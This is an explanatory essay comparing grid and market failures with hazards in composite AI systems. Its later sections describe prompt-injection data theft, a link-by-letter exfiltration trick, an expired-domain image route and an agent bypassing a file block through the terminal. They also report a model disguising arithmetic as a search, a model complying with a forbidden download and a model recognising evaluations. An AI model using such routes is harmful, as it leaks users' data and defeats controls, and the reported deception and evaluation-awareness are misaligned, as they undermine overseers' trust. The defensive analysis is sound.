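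On April 27, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, used simulations of the next day to decide how many conventional plants it needed to control the voltage, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the US research institute EPRI. One of the two plants it had chosen in the southwest became unavailable that night, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. The number of conventional plants running on April 28 was the lowest of the year. EPRI adds that the reports published by the time of its review did not describe the network layout that the simulations assumed. The layout matters because operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions on the morning of April 28, and reconnecting lines that the simulations had left out would raise the voltage.

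Two utilities that own Spanish power plants, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so its focus on the operator's decisions is unsurprising. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that the plants it had connected were sufficient for voltage control and that some failed to provide the control the rules required. The panel's findings partly support both sides. Several conventional plants met their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and plants that missed the target faced no financial penalty. Much of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage also had to be switched on by hand, and the last 38 seconds were too short for that.

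Bialek describes the interaction between the swings and the voltage as "overlooked", but also writes that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected". These statements can both be true because grid engineers know that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, but the operators evidently did not expect the rise to make plants disconnect faster than anyone could react.

The grid had also shown warning signs. On April 22, voltage in southwest Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places, and some customers' equipment disconnected. Two days later, voltage fell just as quickly. EPRI considers rapid voltage changes a known risk from then on. According to EPRI, almost all other grids with a lot of wind and solar power had stopped using fixed ratios ten to twenty years earlier.

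### Unpredictable, or not analyzed?

In all three cases someone could have described the dangerous interaction beforehand, but what stood in the way of a fuller prediction differed:

| | 2003 blackout | Flash Crash | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one can show on paper | Each lost line adds load to the others | Selling speeds up when traders resell to one another | Each disconnected plant raises the voltage for the others |
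| What needs simulation | How far the failures spread | Whether the price collapses | Whether a given fall in output starts a runaway |
| Main obstacle | The utility didn't routinely run its tools, and the coordinator's tool lacked data | Traders' rules were secret | Relay voltages and rooftop solar were mostly invisible to the grid operator |
| Maier's scale | Simple or weak | Weak or strong, depending on rules nobody could see | Simple loop, weak runaway |
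| SEBoK's scheme | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The 2003 blackout went unpredicted more because of the analysis than because of the system, since the tools existed and somebody only had to use them with correct data. The Flash Crash was closer to unpredictable, because no outsider could have obtained the data. The Iberian case lies in between. Nobody could have predicted that a transformer near Granada would disconnect at 12:32:57, but a detailed simulation that included relays might have shown that the grid was close to a runaway.

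Albustami and Taha make a similar distinction. They compare the minute-by-minute path to a "black swan", a rare event that seems obvious only afterwards, and the mechanism to a "gray rhino", a large, visible threat that people neglect. All three failures fall into one class under SEBoK's scheme, so the scheme can't be used to distinguish a utility that didn't run its software from a market that no outsider could model.

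Separate ownership made prediction harder in each case. In 2003 the coordinator lacked data about a neighbor's line, and in 2010 the trading firms kept their programs to themselves. Even after the event, the Spanish government's investigation had trouble getting permission to publish what companies had told it. Only one of the 67 companies it asked agreed without conditions, according to Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

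### The problem of hindsight

Knowing the outcome makes a failure look easier to foresee than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible endings. People who were told that one ending had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

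Accident reports also risk hindsight bias. The panel's list of causes for the Iberian blackout includes low safety margins, manual switching and badly set relays. Investigators compiled it after they knew which weaknesses had mattered, and a similar search of a grid that never failed would probably find weaknesses too. Spain had operated with high voltages and frequent disconnections for years without a blackout, so predicting one whenever those conditions occurred would nearly always have been wrong.

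The simulations have this problem as well. Albustami and Taha chose their ten changes knowing what had happened in Spain, and the 57 runs without those changes produced no collapse. An engineer who had used the first version of the model in early 2025 might have concluded that the grid was safe. Their screening method predicts dangerous events without simulating each one in full. It flagged the fall in output before it happened in the model, but it also flagged 45 of the 73 other events on its list. An operator with those results would have learned that the grid was fragile, but not which event would bring it down.

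Evidence from before a failure is more convincing, because the outcome can't have influenced it. The voltage surge of April 22 and the rules in Portugal are both evidence of this kind. In 2003 the industry already required that the grid be able to survive the loss of any single component, and FirstEnergy didn't need to know about the blackout to check that. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the Iberian failure the first of its kind, which partly excuses missing it. But according to Power Magazine, the panel also found that the Iberian failure's root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe.

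Blame is partly separate from predictability, since a company can break a rule whether or not anyone could foresee the result. Spain's competition regulator has opened cases over the blackout, and El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. The most serious cases include those against Iberdrola and Redeia, the parent company of Red Eléctrica.

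A fairer test of foreseeability would be to run a screening method on data from ordinary days as well as the day of the failure. If the method flagged April 28 and only a few other days that spring, operators could have acted on the warning by starting another conventional plant. If it flagged every sunny day, the result would support changing the rules on voltage control, but it would not have helped operators decide what to do that morning.

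## What can combined AI systems do that their parts cannot?

Composite AI systems join AI models with other models, tools, data or people so that they act as one system. They are easier to study than an event like the Flash Crash, which nobody can rerun without the large sale. Researchers can remove a component from a composite AI system, repeat the task and compare the scores. Even a single AI agent is composite, because it consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working. Larger systems put several agents on the same task, with or without a coordinator.

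A combination can outdo its parts in different ways, and some simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart:

- The gain can be a sum. If two agents each solve a problem 30 percent of the time and work separately, at least one of them succeeds 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7²), provided that somebody can recognize the right answer.
- The parts can complement each other. Suppose a language model turns 90 percent of word problems into the right formula but calculates badly. A calculator can't read the problems at all. Together they solve 90 percent, though each alone solves almost none.
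- The result can be new, in that it depends on how the parts affect one another as they work. Separate tests of the parts then don't predict it, even if the tests cover every skill the task needs.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system that found it. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Another model,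 GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check line by line.

People were part of this system too. They chose the versions of the problem and moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising. They also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of one agent's time. The team certainly gained speed by adding up the agents' work, but it is harder to know whether it did anything that the same number of isolated agents couldn't have done. If each isolated agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. The exchange of ideas between groups suggests that the team was more than 10,000 separate attempts,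 but OpenAI doesn't report a run in which the agents couldn't exchange messages, so we can't tell how much the exchange contributed.

OpenAI didn't forecast the result, though it hoped for one. It had started the effort because its new model was doing unusually well on tests and it had heard rumors that others had solved two famous problems. An early success surprised the company, when nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI had included that question as an easier problem.

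The origin of the method is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the progress he and Levent Alpöge were making and then adopted their method. OpenAI denies this and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. If the method did come from outside, the agents' interaction explains less of the result.

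### Abilities that appear as one model grows

Researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear as developers make a single model larger. Developers train the larger model from scratch, and nobody can take out its additional parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and test them alone. The parts of a composite system usually exist beforehand, so researchers can test each one by itself.

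Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict such abilities. In a typical example, a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

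In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with the size of the model, the score still shoots up:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
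|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that small models were already improving on a finer measure while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only chooses among given answers.

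Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, made a different objection, that even a real jump in a score is not evidence of emergence. A computer program may fail until somebody writes its last few lines and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergent. They would reserve the word for cases where the network has reorganized itself so that a much shorter description predicts what it does. One candidate they discuss is a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal picture of the board, though they consider even that evidence incomplete.

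Researchers have since trained the same model many times from different random starting values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) showed that the choice of starting values can make progress on the same task look either smooth or sudden. It also found that models of equal size fall into two clusters, one that has learned the task well and one that has not.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it learns, using ten training runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once. All ten runs of the two largest models learned it, but some runs of the smaller ones never did. In a run that learned it, the probability the model gave to the right token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped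 between two consecutive saved copies of the model. That probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues put the new patterns into the last version saved before the jump, that version could do most of what the later one could.

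The timing of a new ability can even be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) covers 30 small language models that differed only in their random start. A simple attention pattern formed before the ability to continue a repeated sequence, typically 975 training steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the training. The models gained the ability in almost the same order as they formed the pattern (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match).

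Some of the jumps result from how abilities are scored, while others are real changes that happen at a random time in each training run and, on average, earlier in larger models. Predicting the real ones requires knowing which sign to watch for inside the model. So far researchers have done this only for particular abilities in small models, and the method doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought of.

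### Two models that each fail alone

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could misuse two AI models together if neither was dangerous alone. They paired a highly capable model that declined harmful requests with a much less capable one that complied. One test had 300 tasks, and success meant producing working code with a deliberate security flaw.

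In the pair with the largest gain, the capable model never succeeded alone and the weaker one succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. The gain was smaller where the weaker model could already do much of the task, as with one that went from 25 to 31 percent.

This gain is a complement, because one model had the skill and the other would comply with the request. Adding up their separate scores would have predicted a success rate of about 3 percent. A table of each model's abilities and refusals would have shown the danger, so this is close to simple emergence on Maier's scale. Researchers had argued before the experiment that checking one model's output couldn't guarantee safety. The experiment added an estimate of how often the combination works.

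For that estimate, Jones and colleagues had one language model write the tasks and another judge the results, because hiring security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The judge may have made mistakes, but they would have to be very lopsided to turn 3 percent into 43. The models tested are also long out of date. Success rose when either model in a pair was stronger, and Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow, but their percentages are no guide to the models of 2026.

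### One model in five arrangements

A scaffold that helps one model may do nothing for another. One of the simplest scaffolds is a prompt that asks the model to write down intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues reported that on mathematical word problems this beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied larger scaffolds. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran each in five arrangements:

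- one agent working alone
- several agents working separately, whose answers a program simply joins together
- several agents under a coordinator
- several agents who debate as equals until they agree
- a mixture of coordinator and debate

Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. There were 260 combinations across six sets of tasks, with one model missing from two of the sets. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets.

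| Task | One agent | Teams, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% to 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% to 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% to 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% to 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% to 35% |

On the sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34 percent, separate agents 35 percent and a coordinated team 28 percent. Across all six sets, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but their results ranged from 81 percent better to 70 percent worse.

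The run logs show why. A single agent building a wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only a third agent did any necessary work, and messages used up much of the budget. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations.

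Most of the gain on the financial task came from adding up the agents' separate work. Agents that never communicated scored 55 percent, achieving about 70 percent of the best team's improvement over a single agent. Coordination added the remaining 8 points, probably because the coordinator could compare findings and catch mistakes.

The teams also made a kind of error that a lone agent can't make. Agents misread each other's messages, took on conflicting tasks or disagreed about the current state of the work. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8 percent with a coordinator, 3.2 percent with debate and 12.4 percent in the mixed arrangement, which had the most complicated rules. But agents under a coordinator also contradicted themselves less and forgot fewer facts they had already established.

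The effects of mixing strong and weak models would have been hard to predict. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator directing strong agents scored 42 percent on the web task, while an all-strong team scored 32 percent. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixed teams under a coordinator did worse than all-strong teams. When Kim and colleagues later tried 13 mixed teams, those under a coordinator averaged 12.6 points below teams of only the strong model. The Anthropic result may therefore be specific to those models or due to chance.

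#### Can anyone predict which team will work?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to predict the score of a new combination. For combinations left out of the fitting, the formula identified the best arrangement 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing and 54 percent for a rule that uses only the model's general ability. This can help a developer choose between arrangements for a familiar kind of task.

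The formula is much worse at predicting the score itself. It accounts for 37 percent of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it. A far simpler formula, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36 percent. The other 16 terms, which describe things such as messages and duplicated work, add only about one percentage point and make the formula slightly worse on a standard measure that penalizes extra terms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula predicts scores poorly on a new kind of task.

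One of their rules is easier to use. If a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents tends not to help. The rule held in 15 of the 16 cases they checked on software and command-line tasks. The office tasks were an exception, because a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and a debating team still did a little better.

Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little of the token budget left to reason well. This limit follows from their fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens for a whole team. OpenAI's 10,000 agents averaged about 13 million tokens each. The results don't conflict, because one concerns how to divide a small budget and the other concerns what agents can do with a very large one.

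The best team size also depends on what one measures. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total token use rose with every agent added, so a developer paying for all the tokens might prefer a smaller team.

### Information that only the group has

A group can be more than a collection of individuals without performing any better. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured these two properties separately in a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

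Agents that all think alike do badly when their numbers must add up to a target. Suppose ten agents, each choosing a whole number, have to reach a total of 324. If they all choose 33, the total is 330, and if they all choose 32, it is 320. They can alternate between the two forever, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. To succeed, the agents have to choose different numbers, for example with four choosing 33 and six choosing 32.

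Riedl tested whether the group's behavior contained information that individual agents' guesses did not. Let V be how far the total is from the target in one round, V′ the same quantity in the next round, and X₁ to X₁₀ the ten agents' guesses, each adjusted for its equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the amount that knowing A reveals about B, in bits. The score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

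A positive score means that the total reveals more about the next round than the sum of what the ten guesses reveal separately. Bar-Yam's three bits are similar because no single bit reveals the rule. The test can miss some cases because if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. The score can then be negative even if the group also carries information that no single agent does.

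Riedl ran 600 games, each with ten GPT-4.1 agents, and used each of three sets of instructions in 200 games. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl also shuffled the data and recalculated the scores to see what they would be without real coordination.

After correction for the errors that short games cause, the scores were above zero under all three sets of instructions. The effect is weak in any one game, so the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of games. Only about 3.5 percent of the games differed significantly from the shuffled data at the 5 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce.

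The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. Agents settled into more distinct roles, and observing any three of them together helped predict the group's next result, which was not true under the other instructions. But observing three agents was no more informative than observing the most informative two of them, so Riedl found no sign of a pattern that needs three agents at once.

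None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups won. Coordination alone didn't predict success either. Groups were more likely to win when their agents both shared information and contributed different pieces of it, though Riedl cautions that cause and effect are hard to separate, since both behaviors develop as a game goes well. In 7,150 earlier games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent cut the odds of winning by about 8 percent.

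The coordination Riedl measured is new in the sense used here, because no agent has it alone. Riedl had reason to look for it, because people who play the same game succeed by taking on different roles. But Riedl does not claim that a team beats one agent, and in this game it probably wouldn't. A single player guessing the whole total could find any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time.

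Another model, Qwen3, had a problem that nobody had designed. Some of its agents got stuck reasoning endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with feedback that depended on the other agents.

### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, went through records of agent teams at work and classified what went wrong. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version of the study used human experts to examine five systems on 150 tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the later collection, which has 1,642 records from seven systems. The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

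- faults in the system's design, such as an agent that ignores its assigned role or keeps repeating a step
- misalignment between agents, such as one that withholds information or ignores what another has told it
- faults in checking the work, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong answer

Many of these failures can also happen to a single agent, which can repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the classification to its own agents' failures. The most common kind was repetition, at 15.7 percent. The two kinds that clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together made up 2.7 percent. Other systems may differ, but these results show that a failure in a multi-agent system isn't necessarily caused by combining agents.

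Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy", and compared agent teams with organizations whose capable members fail because of a bad structure. Their evidence is that they tried clearer roles and better coordination, and these didn't fix the problems. But those experiments changed the structure, not the model, so they are weak evidence about what better models would do. A stronger model might repeat itself less and check its work more carefully, which would remove many of the failures that a lone agent can also have. The argument that failures will persist is stronger where each agent lacks information that another has, since even a more capable agent can't use a message it never receives.

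Some of these failures are foreseeable from the way a team is set up. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples in which agents had to estimate a probability:

- Agents criticized one another's estimates, and a correct minority view disappeared.
- Agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.
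- Agents looked for consensus and settled near the midpoint.

All three examples match what one would expect of people working under the same rules. The researchers think it is feasible to predict a team's most likely failure from its specification alone. The examples can't establish this, because the researchers matched each one to a type of failure after seeing the result. A proper test would be to write down the expected failure for a number of new teams before running them.

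## Which kind of emergence do hazardous AI combinations most resemble?

To list a team's likely failures, developers need to know which ones can be predicted from the design and which appear only when the team runs. Maier's scale sorts behavior in roughly this way, but the researchers who study hazardous combinations of AI don't use it, so placing their findings on the scale is an inference. The placement depends on whether the question is if a hazard can occur, how often it will occur, or when.

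### A hazard that a list reveals

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described a hazard that users can find without running anything. It arises if one AI agent has all of the following:

- access to private data, such as the user's files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker may have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data to an attacker

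The agent's language model receives the user's request and the content it works on as a single sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which instructions come from the user. An attacker can therefore write a web page that instructs the agent to look up private information and send it somewhere. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three ingredients. For example, an agent that can't communicate externally may still try to follow the page's instructions, but it can't send the information out.

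Suppose a user can give an agent any of four tools:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Yes | No | No |
| Email inbox, reading only | Yes | Yes, since anyone can send an email | No |
| Web page reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | No | No | No |

No tool has all three ingredients. The file reader and the inbox are safe together by this rule, because neither can send anything out. Adding the web page reader to either one gives the agent all three, since it can put stolen data into the address of a page it requests from the attacker's site. Four tools can be combined in 16 ways, including using none, and the rule forbids six of them. Any two of the ingredients are harmless together, so someone who tested only pairs of ingredients would find no problem, as with the deadlock that needs three programs.

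*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking agents one at a time can't rule out such hazards. Suppose one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and anyone with both can reach a forbidden capability. Each agent passes its own check, but the pair is unsafe. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's more useful result is a quick way to find them. A program starts with the agents' capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the capabilities those rules produce, and repeats until nothing new appears. In an example about booking a trip, two starting capabilities lead to ten more in five rounds. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the list of rules, so even a long list is practical to check once somebody has written it.

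On Maier's scale this is simple emergence. The reduced model is a table with three columns, and it predicts the hazard.

### How good are real inventories?

Writing the list of forbidden combinations is the hard part. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to do this for "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry and used a program to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They also drew up ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained one.

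Most of these alarms were false because the program assigned labels by searching for telltale words and code, which it often misinterpreted. When a person checked a sample of 200 alarms with help from two language models, only about 18 percent held up after weighting. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of all the pairs are truly risky, and checking each skill separately would miss all of those pairs.

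An inventory also can't show what the model will do with its capabilities. Wang and colleagues gave several models a pair of skills and directly asked them to download and run a program, which was forbidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download the program in all 39 trials and to run it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. A separate control kept the request the same and varied the skills. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed, presumably because the agent could download and run programs with its built-in tools. The skills therefore added no danger in that test, and the 39 trials are evidence about the model rather than the combination.

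Whether two skills interact also depends on the task, according to *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026). In some tasks, a skill that lists files may supply the names that another skill puts into a report, or the output of a security audit may make a later installation look justified. A list of capabilities can still catch such a pair, but it will also flag the pair in tasks where the skills never interact.

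### Running the real parts

Nobody has a reduced model that predicts Haiku would comply and Sonnet would refuse. Somebody has to run the combination to find out, which suggests weak emergence. Running it can be close to an exact simulation, because the most complicated component is a file that developers can copy exactly and often connect to the same tools that customers use. Engineers who simulate a power grid, by contrast, have to approximate its generators and relays.

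*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI predicts a new model's misbehavior before release. Researchers take past conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then count how often each kind of misbehavior appears in the replies. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates.

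Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favors that assumption.

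The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a behavior that needs both a model and a tool. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They found that most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and they think they have since fixed the main difference. If the environments had matched exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

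Tools make the environment hard to copy because their replies depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a company's files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 12 percent of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original files and a database of past replies, among other things, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing.

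### Random answers and rare ones

Language models usually choose each token at random from a weighted list, so the same request can produce 9,999 harmless answers and then a harmful one. Although this resembles strong emergence in Maier's sense, which simulation reproduces inconsistently, a behavior with a stable frequency fits better under weak emergence, even if no single run is sure to show it. The grid failure that occurs in 12 of 1,000 simulated runs is an example.

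Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a behavior occurs without ever having seen it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a model assigns a probability to every possible answer. This let them calculate the chance of a harmful answer to each test query, even if the model had given only harmless ones. They then looked at how that chance rises among the riskiest queries.

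Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 percent each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, the exponents are −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks to two-thirds of its size when the group becomes ten times smaller. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to go on shrinking by the same factor:

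| Riskiest share of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 0.001% | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

If Q(n) is the minimum chance of a harmful answer among the riskiest 1/n of queries, then −log Q(n) is proportional to n⁻ᶜ, where c is about 0.18 in this example. A service that receives 100,000 such queries should expect about one with at least a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although none of the 1,000 test queries had a chance close to that.

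Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance of a harmful response to any one of 90,000 queries, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is imprecise, but a developer who learns that the highest chance is probably between 0.2 and 20 percent can expect the problem to appear in use. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that users do not change their approach after a refusal.

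Strong emergence is a better label where the estimate is unstable. The calculator-hacking forecast came close to this, because details of the environment that the researchers had not matched changed the rate about 21-fold. The hacking is weak emergence if their fix works. Simulation is also less reliable if a model acts differently when it recognizes a test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research reports that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

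### Is any of it spooky?

Simulation reproduces the group behavior described in two papers on AI agents, although the descriptions can sound like spooky emergence. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents that compete for resources, hand work to one another and make joint decisions, refers to failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of agents developed a shared bias although the agents showed none when tested alone. In both cases, researchers found the behavior by running the agents together. It can't be reduced to individual agents in the sense that tests of one agent at a time don't show it, just as tests of one car at a time don't show a traffic jam.

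To find evidence for spooky emergence, engineers would have to record everything that went into a run, including each random choice and tool reply, and replay it with the same models. The replay would have to come out differently in a way that known hardware quirks couldn't explain. Even then, the most likely cause would be an input that somebody had failed to record. Nobody seems to have reported such a case, so there is currently no reason to put any AI hazard in this class.

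### Surprise to those who had not looked

Surprise is much more common. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which people had found ways to steal data by the same basic mechanism. The earliest case was in April 2023. The term "prompt injection", for hiding instructions in content that a model reads, dates from 2022. In SEBoK's terms, the hazard was strongly emergent for each company that didn't expect it, even though the company could have learned of it from the previous case.

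Calculator hacking is a milder example. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that auditing simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They caution that a single fairly common behavior is limited evidence of how sensitive such audits are.

### What a power grid does not do

The comparison with systems of systems fails in several ways, most importantly because attackers search AI systems for bad combinations. Attackers can also damage a power grid, but in Ohio nobody was directing the overloads toward the next weak line. If an attack on an AI agent works once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker can try 5,000 times, the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent. For this reason, Willison considers stopping 99 percent of attacks a failing grade in security.

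Anthropic commissioned a test in 2026 in which none of 720 attempts to mislead its coding agent succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation, with good reason. If the attempts had been 720 separate tests, the result would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent, but they used only 72 scenarios. An attacker would also look for a scenario outside the 72.

Attackers also exploit errors in the inventory. Anthropic's chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for every letter and got the chatbot to spell out its user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic closed the gap. Salesforce let its agent load images only from approved addresses, but one of them had expired, and security researchers registered it. Willison's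 rule covers both attacks, but the designers' inventories wrongly treated outside communication as blocked. Kopetz and colleagues would probably call these routes hidden channels.

A fixed restriction is more reliable here than a model's judgment. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits the requests ChatGPT can send. Malicious instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but attackers have a much harder time getting data out. Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI doesn't recommend it for everyone.

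Updates do less to set AI combinations apart, since the owners of any system of systems also change its parts. But a new model can change everything an agent does at once. In the experiment with skills, swapping one Claude model for another turned all 39 attempts into refusals. Williams and colleagues also found that the typical rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than when a new one replaced it, although OpenAI was adjusting the model's instructions at the time. A forecast can therefore go out of date within weeks.

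The set of tools is also open-ended. The 5,128 skills in the registry that Wang and colleagues used make about 13 million pairs and 22 billion triples. Nobody can run them all, and Willison points out that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different sources. An inventory works better here because it only has to cover the tools that one user has installed. Wang and colleagues' program checks a new skill against those already present in less than a millisecond. But it looks only for the ten forbidden combinations on its list, and new tools may make others possible.

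Finally, agents adapt to restrictions. Google's coding tool Antigravity stopped its agent from opening a protected file with the usual file reader, but in a demonstration attack the agent read the file with a terminal command. Someone would have expected this if they had noted that the terminal can read any file, rather than describing it only as a tool for running programs.

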